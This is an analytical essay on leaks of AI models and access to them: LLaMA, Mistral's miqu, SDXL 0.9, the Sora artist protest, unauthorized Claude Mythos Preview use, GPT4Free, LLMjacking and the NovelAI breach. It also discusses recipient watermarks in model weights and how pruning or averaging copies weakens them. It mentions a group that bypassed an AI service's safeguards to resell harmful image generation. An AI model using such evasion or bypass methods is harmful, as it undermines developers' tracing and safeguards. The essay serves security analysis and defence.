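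They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them and what safeguards it had used to stop the model from spreading. They wanted answers by 15 June. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the press but told a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

Most of the experts VentureBeat quoted disliked the letter. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, considered the release an acceptable risk because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models. He added that a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, so LLaMA had made little difference to how such models spread. Nobody could have relied on that argument in March, though it was reasonable by June. Adam Thierer,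 a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the letter as a veiled threat to open-source developers.

### Did the leak lead to Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta released a successor, *Llama 2*, on far more permissive terms. Its page for the model offered the weights to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". People still had to request a link and accept a licence, but they no longer had to be researchers. Meta later warned that links expired after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. An expiring link might have stopped Presser's shortcut, but it would not have affected the torrent.

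The leak may have helped push Meta into opening its models. It showed Meta how many people wanted to build on its work, and a policy of restricting access would have been harder to enforce afterwards, and perhaps a little absurd. But this inference rests on the order of events, and there are other explanations. Nevo believed that Meta had intended to open LLaMA all along, and the company had publicly defended openness both before and after the leak. Zuckerberg later set out his reasons for releasing models, and in the passage quoted by LWN, a news site for open-source developers, he cited wider access, safety and keeping power out of the hands of a few companies, but did not mention the leak.

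Without an internal document or an account from someone who took part in the decision, the leak is at most a possible influence on it. Nor did the leak commit Meta to openness permanently. When Meta published an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in 2026, Willison (2026) described the company as being "back in the open weights game", which implies that it had stopped releasing open weights.

### Why a gate fails when many people pass through it

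A firm that sends out weights needs every recipient to keep them private, because a single copy is enough. Suppose that each of N people holding the file has a probability p of leaking it. One person keeps it private with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, all N keep it private with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With Nevo's figures, where N is 50 and p is 0.02, the chance of at least one leak is about 64 per cent. He was describing a firm's most trusted employees, whereas a gated release may go to thousands of people the firm has never met. The table compares his 50 holders with a hypothetical release to 3,000.

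| Chance that any one holder leaks | At least one leak among 50 holders | At least one leak among 3,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 26% |

Even if only one in 1,000 holders would leak the model, a group of 3,000 would include three leakers on average. To keep the overall risk of a leak below 5 per cent, the firm would need holders who each had less than about a one in 58,000 chance of leaking. An application form probably couldn't establish that about anyone.

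Nobody outside Meta can calculate p for LLaMA, because that requires the number of recipients, which the senators asked for. Even with that number, one leak is too few for a reliable estimate.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because recipients read the same news, belong to the same professional circles and may react to the same events. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that nothing provokes them and nobody leaks. In the remaining one in ten, the firm angers researchers, and each of the 3,000 has a one in 100 chance of leaking. Each person's overall chance is still one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one leak is now about 10 per cent instead of 95, because either about thirty people leak or nobody does.

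So if p is a true average, shared influences make a leak less likely than the formula suggests. But firms don't know the true average, and a firm that judges its recipients when there is no dispute will underestimate the risk of a leak during one. A shared belief that leaking is harmless would also raise everyone's p. LLaMA's recipients had some reason to believe this, since Meta had presented the release as a way of "further democratizing access" to AI. Presser thought Meta would damage its reputation if it pursued people for using something it advertised as open source.

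The number of people with the file is also easy to underestimate. Meta might approve one professor whose whole laboratory then uses it, and anyone who breaks into the laboratory's computers gets it too. The risk grows with time, since a recipient who is content this year may fall out with Meta next year and still have the file.

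## Partners and customers who publish model files

Developers also send weights to business partners, sometimes before the public has heard of the model. In January 2024 an employee of one such company apparently put a Mistral model online. A developer has fewer business partners than Meta had applicants, so it can choose them more carefully. But it usually approves a whole company, which then decides which of its staff can access the weights.

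### Why developers send out the file

Many customers want to run a model on their own machines. A bank may refuse to send its clients' records to another firm's servers. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes vendors that ship the same model to many licensees, who run it on company servers, workstations or personal devices. More efficient designs have made this easier. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights, but it uses only 5.1 billion of them at a time and runs on a single data-centre chip. When customers run a model themselves, the developer loses the control it would have had by hosting it.

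A developer may also let another company host the model and sell access to it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the developer sends each host a copy of the model and the host uses it to run a service. The host can still monitor its users and close their accounts, but the developer has to trust the host to do so and to keep the host's staff from copying the file.

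Chip makers want access to a model before its launch so that they can make it run fast on their hardware. Their engineers can do some of this work with a dummy file of the same shape, filled with random numbers. But they need the real weights to check that the answers stay accurate after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This work produces several versions of the file on several test machines, and the developer can easily lose track of them.

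Outside evaluators can test a lot through a login, but they need the model file to study the model's internal workings or see how easily someone could retrain it. If they find something alarming and the developer cancels the release, the evaluators still have the file.

### The miqu file

According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted the link on 4chan that day. The model had 70 billion weights, which would fill about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The Hugging Face page of miqudev, *miqu-1-70b*, offered three smaller files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, or roughly three to six bits per weight. Whoever prepared the files had therefore quantised the model heavily, and people with a powerful home computer could run it.

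Miqudev said almost nothing about the model except that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Users soon noticed how good it was. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Second State's *miqu 1 70b* (2024) reproduced another user's test, which placed the model just behind Mistral Medium, a model Mistral offered only as a paid service.

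These clues pointed to Mistral but could not prove where the model came from. Anyone can adopt a prompt format, and a model trained on Mistral's answers would also have sounded like Mistral. Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. This was a reasonable guess because the company had released its previous model by posting a torrent with little explanation.

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make that model so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had finished the main training on the day it released its first public model. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly", which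 is hard to reconcile with giving it to only a few selected customers, unless he meant that Mistral had put few restrictions on them.

He responded mildly, proposing an edit to the model's description on miqudev's page under the title "Might consider attribution". The page's history lists the edit under both their names, so miqudev apparently accepted it. A copy of the page from about a year later shows all three files still there.

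Mistral had little reason to be harsher. The model was old, and Mensch used the occasion to say that the company had made good progress since. Nevo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Harris, described Mistral as a strong supporter of open source that published its smaller models and sold access to its larger ones. He thought it had been lax with this model. A takedown notice would also have drawn attention to a file that thousands of people could already have copied.

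The public evidence doesn't establish why the employee did it. Mensch called the employee "over-enthusiastic", which suited Mistral because it made the breach sound like a compliment and placed the blame outside the company. Miqudev gave no reason on the page and didn't ask for money there. The name may have been a deliberate hint, which would suggest someone who enjoyed the guessing game, but a believer in open AI could have chosen it too. Nevo agreed with his interviewer, Rodriguez, that the leaker probably didn't expect serious consequences, and Mensch's joke can only have encouraged other customers to expect none either.

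### SDXL 0.9

In June 2023 Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9, an image generator that could run on a good home graphics card. People could use it through the company's website, but the weights were for research only. Researchers had to apply for them on Hugging Face with an academic email address. The company planned to publish the next version openly in mid-July.

In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, multimodalart, told a user that Stability AI had asked for infringing files to be removed and that the page would be private until "the leaked model" was gone. The user deleted a folder of SDXL files. The exchange doesn't specify the version, though 0.9 is the most likely, or identify the original leaker. An approved researcher is an obvious suspect, but the files could also have come from an intruder or someone inside Stability AI.

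If the leaked version was 0.9, a belief in openness is a rather weak explanation. The leaker could have waited a few weeks for an openly published model, so impatience or a wish to be first would explain the leak at least as well. Stability AI asked for the files to be removed even though it was about to publish a better version. Mistral left its files up, although as far as Nevo knew, it had not necessarily intended to publish them. A leaker therefore can't count on every firm reacting as Mistral did.

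Few partner leaks are publicly documented. In 2026 Liu and colleagues still used LLaMA and miqu as their examples. The true number may be higher, because a developer and its customer can both prefer to settle the matter quietly.

### How a recipient mark works

Mensch said the leaked file was watermarked. A watermark is a small, deliberate change to the weights that the developer can later detect. If every copy has the same watermark, it only proves whose model was leaked. A recipient mark differs from copy to copy, so it also shows which recipient's copy leaked. Mensch didn't say which kind Mistral used or whether it had helped to trace the leak.

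To mark its copies, a developer first gives each recipient a different code. A code of n bits, each a 0 or a 1, has 2^n possible values. A developer with 200 recipients needs 8 bits, which give 256 codes, because 7 bits give only 128.

But with 200 of the 256 possible 8-bit codes in use, a developer that misreads a single bit gets a different code, which has about a 78 per cent chance of belonging to an innocent recipient. If the developer misreads each bit 5 per cent of the time, it will read all eight correctly only 66 per cent of the time. Storing each bit three times and taking a majority vote lengthens the code to 24 bits and raises the success rate to 94 per cent. Storing each bit five times takes 40 bits and raises it to 99 per cent. There are more efficient ways to correct errors, but they all need extra bits.

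The developer then writes the code into the weights. Liu and colleagues designed their method for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of their work among many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each piece of text. The standard code has 16 positions with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The developer prepares a small adjustment to the weights for each value at each position, 64 in total, and makes a recipient's copy by adding the 16 that match that recipient's code. For two of the smaller models Liu and colleagues tested, preparing the adjustments took one to two hours on one data-centre chip, and making each copy took at most a few seconds on a desktop computer.

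The adjustments are meant to have very little effect in ordinary use. Each position in the code has a secret trigger, such as a string of odd punctuation. When the developer puts that trigger before a question, the adjustment pushes the router towards an expert reserved for the value at that position.

The developer can read the mark in a leaked file by running the model with each trigger and noting which reserved experts the router chooses. It can also subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and calculate which of the 64 adjustments explain the difference. Both methods recovered every code from unaltered copies. If someone offers the leaked model only through a website, the developer has to rely on the model's answers. Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 complete codes this way, using 128 questions per copy.

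Developers can also mark models that don't use a mixture of experts. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Lenovo, that needs no extra training. It changes some of the numbers that represent pieces of text so that they satisfy equations only the developer knows. The changes are in different places in each user's copy, and each copy has its own secret key for finding them.

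When the developer reads a mark, it can fail to recognise a marked copy or name the wrong recipient. A stricter test reduces false accusations but misses more marked copies. Guo and colleagues check 50 places in the model and, in one setting, accept a match only if at least 30 fit the user's key. Each place has a 20 per cent chance of fitting an innocent user's key. They calculate a 0.007 per cent chance of wrongly matching anybody among 100,000 users. For 200 users, the same formula gives a chance of about one in seven million.

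The formula assumes that the 50 places are independent, and it covers only accidental matches. If an employee of the developer sends one customer the copy meant for another, the test will identify the wrong company with high confidence.

### Whether marks survive changes to the model

People who leak or download a model often change it, whether or not they want to hide its origin. Of these changes, quantisation seems to threaten a developer's identifying mark the least. When Guo and colleagues reduced three models from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then 4, they still detected every user's mark, except in the smallest model at 4 bits, where detection fell to 84 per cent. Liu and colleagues compared weights directly and recovered all their codes at 2 bits with two common quantisation methods and at 3 bits with another. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also reports that its marks remained effective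 after quantisation. If Mistral's mark had been as durable as these, compressing the model to the size of miqudev's files would probably not have removed it.

Results for fine-tuning are more mixed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models and could still read at least 98 per cent of the positions in each code, but the test was fairly light, with 300 steps of two examples each. Guo and colleagues used up to 100,000 examples and estimated that they would still succeed 99.96 per cent of the time with typical models. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, most but not all models kept their marks.

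More evidence comes from ownership marks, which are the same in every copy. *DNF* (2026) compared several and found that fine-tuning reduced detection of one to zero, while another stayed at 100 per cent. The mark in *ForgetMark* (2026) faded as fine-tuning continued. These failures suggest that recipient marks could fail too, since they must preserve a whole code rather than just a yes or no.

A merge combines the weights of two or more related models, which can weaken an ownership mark. *CTCC* (2025) found that its mark weakened as the marked model's share of the merge fell. *KinGuard* (2026) found that merging quickly erased two older marks, while its own remained detectable nearly 100 per cent of the time. By contrast, the maker of *miqu 1 103b GGUF* built a larger model by stacking three overlapping blocks of layers from the same version of miqu. This copies layers without blending them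 with another model's, so a developer who compared the weights could probably still find a mark in them.

Nearly all of these tests come from the people who invented the marks, which may help explain why their own marks usually do best. They also chose the attacks, and a determined leaker may find one they didn't think of or learn how a particular scheme works. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who suspects that the mark involves rarely used experts and deletes the least-used quarter of them. The models worked almost as well as before, but the developer could read only 69 to 77 per cent of the positions by watching the router. It could still recover every code by comparing weights, because deleting an expert doesn't remove the adjustment that pointed to it. That comparison requires the leaked file, so it wouldn't help against someone who offers the model only as a service.

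### When recipients compare their copies

Recipients who pool their copies are a harder problem. The copies differ only in their marks, so two recipients can find where the marks differ by subtracting one file from the other. They can also average the two files. *DeepMarks* (2018) listed resistance to such collusion as a requirement for marking copies.

*AquaLoRA* (2024) shows what happens to a simple code in an image generator when two copies are averaged. The developer could still read the bits that were the same in both copies, but the result was close to a coin toss where they differed. If two of the 200 recipients with 8-bit codes average their copies, their codes will differ in about four places, which leaves four readable bits. About thirteen recipients will have codes that match those four bits, and about eleven of them will be innocent.

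Developers can better identify recipients who pool their copies by using longer codes designed for the purpose. Liu and colleagues use a type named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos, which assigns values at random, with some more likely than others at each position. They also get more information from an averaged file by comparing weights. If three recipients average their copies and two of them share a value, the adjustment for that value appears at two-thirds of its normal strength, and the adjustment for the third recipient's value appears at one-third. The developer looks for a group of recipients whose codes would produce the whole pattern and accuses nobody if more than one group fits.

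The table shows the largest group of colluders from which Liu and colleagues always identified at least one member.

| Code | Possible codes | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 values | 65,536 | 8 | 3 | None |
| 16 positions, 4 values | 4.3 billion | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 values | 281 trillion | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The shortest code is more than long enough to give each of 10,000 recipients a different one, but it could not reliably expose even two who worked together. A developer that expects collusion therefore needs a code far longer than the minimum. The 100 in the bottom row means little, because if all 100 recipients are guilty, accusing any of them is correct.

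Other methods have lower limits. Guo and colleagues detected up to eight colluding users with one model and one group of settings, but the limit varied with the settings. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied models that several organisations train together. It found that marks without protection against collusion identified a single leaker about as well as its own scheme did, but failed when participants pooled their copies.

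Stronger marks can also make the model worse. *ZK-Trace* (2026) traced all 160 single copies in one test and 712 of 720 averaged pairs without naming an innocent party, but its protection against collusion among three recipients lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on one dataset and 6.1 on another. Liu and colleagues' marked models kept 96.9 per cent of the originals' accuracy on average, which they call a negligible loss. But one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent, which a paying customer might well notice.

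This protection against collusion may matter little for partner leaks. Collusion requires employees of different customers to find and trust one another, and according to Mensch, one person was responsible for the miqu leak.

### From the copy to the leaker

A mark, like the download link in the LLaMA torrent, proves at most whose copy leaked. If the mark belongs to a bank, the leaker may be a bank employee, an intruder on the bank's network, or a member of the developer's staff who prepared the copy. Liu and colleagues allow for this by assuming that someone can obtain a licensed copy illicitly, for example through a weakness in the supply chain.

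The developer can narrow the search by giving a separately marked copy to each person who will handle the model. If 200 customers have 30 such people each, the developer needs 6,000 different codes, which take at least 13 bits each before error correction. But colleagues may share a copy or leave it on a common server, and then the mark again identifies only a group. In that case, the customer's access logs may help identify the person more than a longer code would.

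A customer can also dispute the mark. The developer holds the list of codes, so an outsider has to trust that it didn't alter the list after the leak. Depositing a sealed list with a third party before sending out the files would help with this. But the developer can also produce any customer's copy itself, so people could still suspect that somebody there leaked it.

Marks may still discourage leaks. *BlackCATT* notes that colluders cannot reliably estimate their chance of being caught. That uncertainty should worry people who want to remain anonymous, as miqudev evidently did, but it would do little to stop someone who intended to put their name to the release and defend it in public.

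Even a perfect recipient mark in the weights would have identified only the customer whose copy miqudev uploaded, not the person who leaked it or the motive. Mensch must have based his claim that an employee leaked it on other evidence, such as the customer's own inquiry or a confession, or on a guess. Mistral would have needed an honest answer from the employee to establish whether the motive was enthusiasm for open AI.

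## Testers and contractors who open up access

A tester who has only a login can let other people use a model but cannot publish its weights the way the person who leaked miqu did. Artists testing Sora publicly shared their access in November 2024, mostly under their own names. The small group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 told almost nobody.

### Three hours of Sora

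OpenAI showed the first Sora clips in February 2024 but did not open the model to the public until December. In between, it gave artists, designers and filmmakers free access. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety report released with the product, reports that more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months.

On 26 November a page appeared on Hugging Face, under the username PR-Puppets, where anybody could type a description and get back a Sora video. The page sent each description to OpenAI with an API key, a kind of long password that a firm's servers check before accepting a program's request. OpenAI had issued the key for early access. OpenAI's computers made the video, and the page displayed it. Visitors needed no account and never got a copy of the model. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*,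 pointed out that this was much less devastating for OpenAI than losing the code and weights.

PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) reproduces a post by X user Kol Tregaskes, who suggested duplicating the page but had tried it without success. A duplicate would have been useless without a working key.

OpenAI ended the experiment after about three hours. By then visitors had made 217 videos, according to Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, the protesters' own website. That is little more than one a minute, and long queues had formed. OpenAI would not confirm to The Verge that the leak was genuine, but it paused access for every early user while it investigated, including testers who had nothing to do with the protest. The pause strongly suggests that the leak was genuine.

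Only about 20 testers took part, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, which credits the figure to The Washington Post. The open letter on the page had 17 named signatories, some of them duos or collectives, and an unstated number of anonymous testers. Even fewer people may have handled the key. Jake Elwes, one of the 17, has written in the first person about deciding to open up access, and credits an anonymous "hacktivist" with helping to organise the letter.

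By the next morning more than 630 people had signed the letter, Quartz reported. Anyone could sign, and the programme had only about 300 testers, so at least about half of the signatures came from people who had never been in it. Those who signed did not necessarily approve of the leak, since the page invited signatures from anyone with whom the letter "resonates". C21Media noted that nobody knew how many of the testers supported what the group had done.

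### What the artists objected to

Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote in *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS* that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback unpaid for OpenAI, a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition and have their Sora films screened, for a reward that the artists thought tiny compared with the publicity OpenAI would get. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before a tester could share it. They concluded that the programme was "art washing", meaning that OpenAI was using artists to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists.

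The artists did not oppose AI in art, and said OpenAI would hardly have invited them if they had. Several had used it for years. Elwes had trained models from scratch and made deepfakes of drag performers with their consent. After joining the programme in October 2024, Elwes told OpenAI that taking part would have to mean engaging critically with the system, and considered using the company's terms of use as Sora prompts. But the programme moved quickly, and Elwes and some of the others grew uncomfortable with the use of unpaid artists, though OpenAI presented the invitation as an honour.

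OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that testers did not have to give feedback or even use the tool. It told Goldman that it had been excited to offer artists free access and would keep supporting them through grants and events. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* adds that OpenAI said it had funded some artists' projects. OpenAI's point that taking part was voluntary is a good answer to any suggestion that it forced people to work, but a weaker answer to the complaint about pay, because people can volunteer and still get a poor deal.

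Another tester thought the deal was fine. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), the artist described free use of a remarkable tool, trips paid for by OpenAI and excellent publicity. The competition prizes were low, at around $1,500, but nobody had to enter. The artist mocked the "rebel" artists for enjoying the same benefits for months before pulling out. This criticism was unfair to Elwes, who had been in the programme for eight weeks at most.

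The two accounts contradict each other about whether testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The Domus writer recalled being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property rights, while the protesters wrote that OpenAI vetted every output. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's position was that testers only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves. Keeping an unreleased product confidential could easily mean asking before posting a video, so both sides may have been describing the same rule as they experienced it, though only the testers' agreement could settle this.

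Boucher (2024), a blogger, wanted companies to pay artists and listen to them, but thought it obvious that a company invites artists to try a product early partly for the publicity. He wondered why people who disliked this had signed up. Elwes accepted that other artists might see nothing wrong with the programme, and acknowledged being privileged enough to break with a big technology company. But Elwes argued that artists who accept "crumbs" start a race to the bottom. This is the better argument for the protest, since one artist's willingness to work for exposure affects what the next one can charge.

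### After the protest

On 9 December, thirteen days later, OpenAI launched a faster version called Sora Turbo for paying ChatGPT subscribers. This removed most of the reason for an early-access programme, so no one could see whether OpenAI would have run it differently. A few early testers still had exclusive access to a pilot feature for making videos with a real person's likeness, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024).

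According to the system card's section on early artist access, artists had found the visible watermark a nuisance, so OpenAI now let paying users download videos without it, though the files still carried hidden data about their origin. OpenAI also concluded that artists needed more freedom with sensitive subjects than ChatGPT allowed. The section does not discuss the protest or mention any change to pay or to the approval of work. The changes it does describe came from nine months of feedback, and OpenAI may well have decided on them before 26 November. There is no sign that the protest led to fairer terms, although such terms might have prevented it.

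There is also no evidence that the leak brought the launch forward. A company can hardly prepare a worldwide product in thirteen days, and Tregaskes thought the leaked version was already optimised.

OpenAI has since discontinued Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app shut down on 26 April 2026, and the API was to follow on 24 September. If the artists had been able to publish the weights, people could still be running Sora today. The protest left some videos, a letter and much press coverage.

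### Protest and openness in the artists' own words

The Sora protest has the best evidence of motive of any case in which someone opened up a model. The artists published their reasons on the same page that gave access to Sora, most of them gave their names, and they charged nothing. Elwes said the group chose to "burn their tokens", giving up both Sora and any future work with OpenAI.

Their letter reads mainly as a protest. Better pay, fewer controls and a less promotional programme would have met most of the complaints while leaving Sora closed. The artists did hope that OpenAI would become "more open", but a company can be more open with its testers without publishing any weights. Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, told Goldman that anyone who went back to OpenAI's original mission of open research would celebrate what the artists did, but the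 artists don't make that argument in their letter.

Elwes's later writing comes closer to a belief in openness. In it, Elwes describes the protest as an attempt to "re-open OpenAI" and asks why the company's intellectual property should be off limits if artists' work is not. This argument rests on reciprocity, so a person could accept it and still feel no obligation to share a model that a firm had trained entirely on material it had paid for. In the longer run, Elwes hoped artists would train their own models on their own data. The letter also directed artists to four existing open video tools, which suggests that the group did not think the public needed Sora in particular.

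Elwes also denied that the protest was "a hack or a leak", because the group had simply connected OpenAI's servers to a web page. He was right that it was not a hack, since OpenAI had issued the key and nobody broke in. But the artists let in people whom OpenAI had not approved and wrote in their letter that they were "releasing this tool", so it was an access leak, though an unusually candid one.

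The Domus writer, an artist, believed in openness more strongly than the protesters did and thought that all generative AI should be open source and free to modify. The writer shared much of their outlook but refused to join them, because open video tools needed hardware and skills that many artists lacked, so giving up Sora would have meant giving up AI. A month or two of a $200 subscription was the cheaper way to make a film.

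### The group that used Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and planned to let only a limited number of companies test it, because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of other people had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

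The users belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members gather intelligence on unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web. One of them was linked to an outside vendor that worked for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group reached the model through a vendor's systems, apparently partly by guessing. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, mentions many attempts before they succeeded.

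It is fairly certain that the access was real. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is hard to fake when the reporter chooses the questions. It is much less certain what the group did with the model. Bloomberg's source said that the members used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, and that they were interested in playing with new models. The source had a strong incentive to describe the group as harmless. The requests ran on servers that the group didn't control, so Anthropic or its vendor should be able to check the claim against the logs.

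Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, wording that acknowledged the report without confirming its contents. It added that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems, and SiliconANGLE (2026) carried a similar assurance about how far the activity had spread. Anthropic gave these assurances within about a day of Bloomberg's report, while it was still investigating, so they reflect only what it had found by then. Even if they were right, they would do little to address the main concern with this model, because a person could have got help with a cyberattack through the vendor's environment without touching Anthropic's other systems.

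Some coverage called this a leak, including Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), which was headlined *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. No weights came out, and the public never got to use the model. It was an access leak to a very small audience if the person linked to the vendor knowingly let the others in, but closer to a shared intrusion if the members each found their own way in. The published reports don't establish which happened.

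### Why curiosity is a different motive

The artists and the Discord group both used a model in ways its owner had forbidden, and neither seems to have charged anyone for access. The artists were protesting, so they needed OpenAI to notice, and their access lasted three hours. The Discord group needed to keep its use hidden from Anthropic, and its access lasted from launch day until at least the demonstration for Bloomberg.

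Nothing in the reports suggests that the group that got hold of Mythos believed in openness. They published no statement, made no demand, and kept the model within a circle smaller than the one Anthropic had chosen. Their silence doesn't prove that they had no such belief, since sharing the model widely would have ended everyone's access within hours. But their reported interest in playing with new models is simple curiosity, probably mixed with the pleasure of having something that other people couldn't get.

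The group then showed the model to a journalist, which was odd because doing so was almost certain to end its access. Perhaps a member wanted recognition, thought the public should know how poorly the model was guarded, or expected to lose access soon anyway. Wanting to inform the public would be a principled motive, but it would concern Anthropic's security, not whether Mythos should be open.

The two groups would respond to different incentives. OpenAI might have satisfied the artists by paying them. Neither better pay nor a promise to publish the weights later would have satisfied the Discord group, whose hobby is finding unreleased models, because the attraction seems to be getting there first. The Discord group was also more worrying, though much smaller, because nobody outside its channel knew that anything was happening, whereas anyone could see what visitors to the Sora page were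 making.

### Free access projects and resold accounts

Other people have given the public free access to paid models already on the market. The best known project is GPT4Free, which a student using the name xtekky put on GitHub in 2023. Its scripts sent users' questions to OpenAI's models through other companies' websites, such as You.com and Quora's Poe, so those companies paid for the answers. OpenAI threatened to sue, but the project survived and later added many more services.

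GPT4Free may not have been ideological, although it was free and its developer worked in the open. Its legal notice described it as an educational project, and people also build such tools to save money, practise programming or gain a following on GitHub. Unlike the artists in the Sora protest, its developer had no tester's agreement to break. The project was also meant to keep working. When one website blocked the scripts, contributors looked for another, whereas the artists had made their point once OpenAI shut off access.

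Giving away access can also harm people outside the AI company. In 2023 Vice reported that a member of a Discord community had collected OpenAI keys that programmers had accidentally left in public code, and used them to offer others free access to GPT-4. OpenAI would bill the keys' owners for that use. Someone might defend GPT4Free by arguing that a rich company should share its model, but that argument doesn't seem to justify running up a stranger's bill.

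Criminals open up access to AI models for profit. In 2024 Sysdig, a cloud security company, found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to access hosted models and resell that access, a practice it named "LLMjacking". It estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group over similar conduct. Microsoft said the group had used customers' stolen keys to enter its AI service, bypassed the safeguards and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

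Giving access away proves little about motive, so it helps to look at who pays for the usage and whether the person responsible accepts any loss or risk. The Sora artists ran up a small computing bill for OpenAI and lost their own access. GPT4Free's developer left the bill to companies that had not agreed to pay it, but did risk a lawsuit. Resellers leave the bill to the customer whose account is charged, who may not notice until the end of the month, and they hide to avoid any consequences themselves.

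All of these can first appear to the firm as a sudden jump in the use of a valid key. OpenAI knew within hours that it was dealing with a protest because the artists said so in a public letter. Without the letter, its engineers would have seen only that one tester's key had been used to make 217 videos in an afternoon, which a thief or an enthusiastic artist could just as easily have done.

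## Outside intruders who publish what they take

Outsiders have also broken into AI companies and passed on what they found. In October 2022 someone got into the code storage of the company behind NovelAI, and within days people were trying to reproduce its pictures on their own computers. In November 2025 a hacker took source code and customer records from Suno, whose AI generates songs, and gave material from the breach to journalists the following summer. The Suno hacker gave a reason unrelated to openness, and the NovelAI intruder is not publicly known to have given one.

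### What NovelAI lost

NovelAI is a subscription service from Anlatan, a company based in Delaware. It started in 2021 as a tool for writing stories with a language model and added an image generator on 3 October 2022. Anlatan built the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model Stability AI had released publicly, on pictures from Danbooru, a site for anime-style art. Customers sent descriptions to the service and received pictures, so they never had the model's weights.

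On 6 October NovelAI announced on Twitter that someone had broken into Anlatan's GitHub storage and that its source code had leaked. The Wikipedia article *NovelAI* quotes a report of the announcement published that month by Gigazine, a Japanese news site. It also quotes ASCII.jp, a Japanese technology site, which wrote in December that the code was probably genuine but that nobody had disclosed how the hack was done. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the intruder had stolen a password, exploited a mistake or had help from an employee.

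Gigazine's report mentioned only source code, but the leak also included weights. In a takedown notice to GitHub that November, Anlatan (2022) accused a user of distributing "our model and development code". The notice is better evidence than a press statement because the company swore under penalty of perjury that it was accurate. The weights mattered more to the public than the code, because hobbyists could run NovelAI's version of Stable Diffusion with free software they already had. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the model was soon all over the internet, and that everyone could make images NovelAI had reserved for paying users.

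Some of the sharing evidently went through 4chan, where LLaMA's torrent would appear five months later. The GitHub project that Anlatan complained about linked to the leaked files and had "4chan" and "lowvram" in its name, which suggests that this version of the software came from 4chan. "Low VRAM" refers to graphics cards with little memory, so somebody had apparently adapted the software for people with cheap computers.

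Anlatan's notices do not mention customer records, but this is only weak evidence that the intruder did not take any, because a copyright complaint would be unlikely to list them. Anlatan had said around the time of the launch that it did not store customers' generated images on its servers. If that was true, an intruder could not have taken those images, but the statement did not cover payment details or the stories customers had written.

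### The intruder's unknown motive

One possible motive for the breach is anger at NovelAI, which had just upset many artists and their admirers that week, particularly in Japan. Danbooru's users often copy pictures to the site from artists' pages elsewhere, and critics objected that Anlatan was charging for a model trained on those pictures. By 5 October Danbooru had announced that it had no connection with NovelAI and did not condone what NovelAI was doing. Virginia Hilton, NovelAI's community manager, told Nieman Lab that she thought the outrage had to do with how accurately the model could imitate anime styles.

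The intruder may have wanted to punish Anlatan, and publishing the model's weights did hurt its business. But an artist who feared imitation would have had little reason to publish them, because giving everyone a free copy of the model made that problem worse.

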